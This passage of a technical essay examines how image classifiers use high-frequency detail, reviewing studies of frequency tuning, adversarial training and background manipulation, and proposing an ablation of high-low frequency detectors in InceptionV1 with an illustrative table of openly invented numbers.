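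Many of the units preferred the highest frequency band tested, around 56 cycles per image, or a wavelength of 4 pixels. This is evidence against the detectors having a special role in how classifiers use fine detail. A network with many units tuned to fine waves can pass fine detail to later layers in many ways, most of which need not involve comparing two regions.

Kong and colleagues found the same preference for high frequencies in adversarially trained versions of both networks, though fewer units had it. They scored how closely each network's distribution of preferred frequencies matched that of neurons in macaque V1, relatively few of which prefer high frequencies. Adversarial training raised the score from 0.763 to 0.817 for ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 for ResNet-18. The standard deviations across repeated tests were between 0.03 and 0.04, so ResNet-18's increase is small compared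 with the variation. Adversarial training seems to shift early units towards lower frequencies without removing their preference for high ones.

Tests that show one frequency at a time are also likely to miss high-low frequency detectors. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) describes a method that shows a network striped patterns of different frequencies and averages each unit's output over the whole image. A detector should respond weakly to uniform stripes at every frequency, so it would appear to have no frequency preference. A Gabor patch might excite a detector if the stripes covered only one side of its receptive field, but the peak of the tuning curve would not show that the unit compares the two sides.

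Wang and colleagues compared the first-layer filters of ordinary and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Neighbouring weights were more alike in the adversarially trained network, which makes its filters smoother and generally less responsive to fine waves. To test whether smoothness itself improves robustness, they smoothed the filters of an ordinary network after training:

new weight = old weight + ρ · (sum of its eight neighbours)

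With ρ = 1, accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Accuracy under a strong attack with ε = 0.03 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, still far below the adversarially trained network's 40.3%. The filters' response to fine detail therefore seems to account for only part of the difference in robustness. The test probably understates that part, because the later layers were not retrained to work with the smoothed filters.

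Wang and colleagues point out that a filter's smoothness is clearly connected to image frequency only in the first layer, because later filters do not act directly on the picture. High-low frequency detectors, for example, have weights that form a broad step from one side of the window to the other, yet they depend on fine detail because some of their inputs respond to it. The smoothness of a detector's weights therefore cannot show how much the detectors contribute. Smoothing the first layer cannot show this either, because that layer feeds every other unit.

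### Changing only the background

Experiments that alter only the background come closer to what the detectors measure, because they can create or remove a frequency difference at an object's outline. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds* (2022) adds random noise to either the object or its surroundings, with ten trials for each picture at each noise level. It compares the two results with

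relative foreground sensitivity = (accuracy with background noise − accuracy with foreground noise) / largest gap possible at the same average accuracy

For example, accuracies of 80% and 60% differ by 20 points and average 70%. The largest possible gap with that average is 60 points, between 100% and 40%, so the relative sensitivity is 20/60, or about 0.33. A negative value means that noise in the background lowers accuracy more.

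Across five networks, pictures of birds and ships had low foreground sensitivity, and noise in the background often did more harm than noise on the object. This agrees with the prediction for a bird in front of a blurred hedge. But background noise can also hide water and sky, which are useful clues to what an object is. A small object also leaves a larger area of background, so the noise there has more total energy even if it is equally strong at each pixel. The result would support the prediction better if the effect were stronger for birds with blurred backgrounds than for birds with sharp ones.

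Blurring a sharp background should have the opposite effect to adding noise, because it creates a frequency boundary where there was none. *Reproduction of Lateral Inhibition-Inspired Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Attention* (2020) tested this on two sets of 7,500 ImageNet pictures. It used a saliency map to estimate where the important object was in each picture, and treated everything outside that area as background. As the blur increased, accuracy fell on ordinary pictures but rose on a set chosen because networks tend to get them wrong.

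The rise could come from a frequency boundary helping the network separate the object from its surroundings, or simply from the blur hiding distracting objects. The fall on ordinary pictures suggests that losing useful context outweighs any benefit from a clearer boundary. In the same experiment, the network kept about half of its original accuracy when the object was completely blurred, so the background alone was often enough for a correct answer. A saliency map can also miss part of an object, and the blur would then create a false boundary inside it.

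A cleaner version could borrow from *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024), which blurs either the object or the background in 72 photographs to compare how networks represent them. The paper replaced photographs that had blank backgrounds, which blur would not have changed, or outlines that looked wrong. The blur has a standard deviation of 5 pixels, which keeps about 15% of the contrast of a 16-pixel wave and almost none of an 8-pixel wave. This is much stronger than the blur in the bird example, so it should produce an obvious frequency boundary around any textured object.

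Other researchers have replaced the background. *Noise or Signal* (2020) provides test images that separate objects from their backgrounds or mix them in new combinations. *Time for a Background Check!* (2020) puts ImageNet objects on white or textured backgrounds. A furry animal should activate the detectors more on white than on an equally fine texture, but changing the background also affects brightness, colour and context. Two textures with the same average colour and contrast but different frequencies would isolate the frequency cue better.

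### Removing the detectors

Schubert and colleagues report no experiment that removes the detectors. The removal experiment proposed earlier for boundaries could also test how the network uses high frequencies. Researchers would switch off the fifteen units in a trained InceptionV1, measure its accuracy on clean, low-pass and high-pass pictures, and make a new heat map.

If the detectors explain the use of high frequencies, a network without them should lose less accuracy than the intact network when a filter removes fine detail. A drop in overall accuracy without the detectors would not be enough to show this. The table shows a possible result, with invented numbers.

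| Network | Clean pictures | Low-pass pictures | Loss from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Without the detectors | 66% | 49% | 17 points |
| Without fifteen similar units | 66% | 47% | 19 points |

Removing the detectors reduces the loss from filtering by 3 points, but removing similar units reduces it by 1 point, so the detectors would account for about 2 of the original 20 points. The comparison units should come from the same branch of mixed3a and have similar average outputs and connection strengths to the next layer. Repeating the test with many matched sets of units would show how much the result varies by chance.

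A further test could remove the detectors, which compare frequencies, and separately remove the HF-factor, which measures high frequencies, from the whole layer's input. The conv2d2 units in the HF-factor also send their outputs to other mixed3a units, so they can pass on fine detail without the detectors. If only removing the HF-factor greatly reduced the network's use of fine detail, the network would mostly be using high frequencies without the detectors. This outcome is more likely, because there are few detectors and they mainly support boundary detection.

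Removing the detectors should have little effect on the heat map, since uniform waves change their outputs only indirectly. A drop in errors at high frequencies much larger than the drop from removing similar units would count against that prediction. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with the four larger detectors in mixed4a removed as well, in case they compensate for the missing units. The loss measured immediately after removal shows what the trained network uses. Retraining could let other units learn to do the same job, so any loss that remains afterward shows what the network cannot replace.

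Shao and colleagues' results show why it is useful to test a correlation with an intervention. They found that training networks to match recordings from the human visual cortex made them more robust to adversarial attacks. The gain in robustness had a correlation of 0.98 with the share of the adversarial perturbations' power between 28 and 56 cycles per image. To test whether this band caused the improvement, they trained other networks to favour it by scrambling the phases of all other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. Robustness did not improve, and in some cases it fell.
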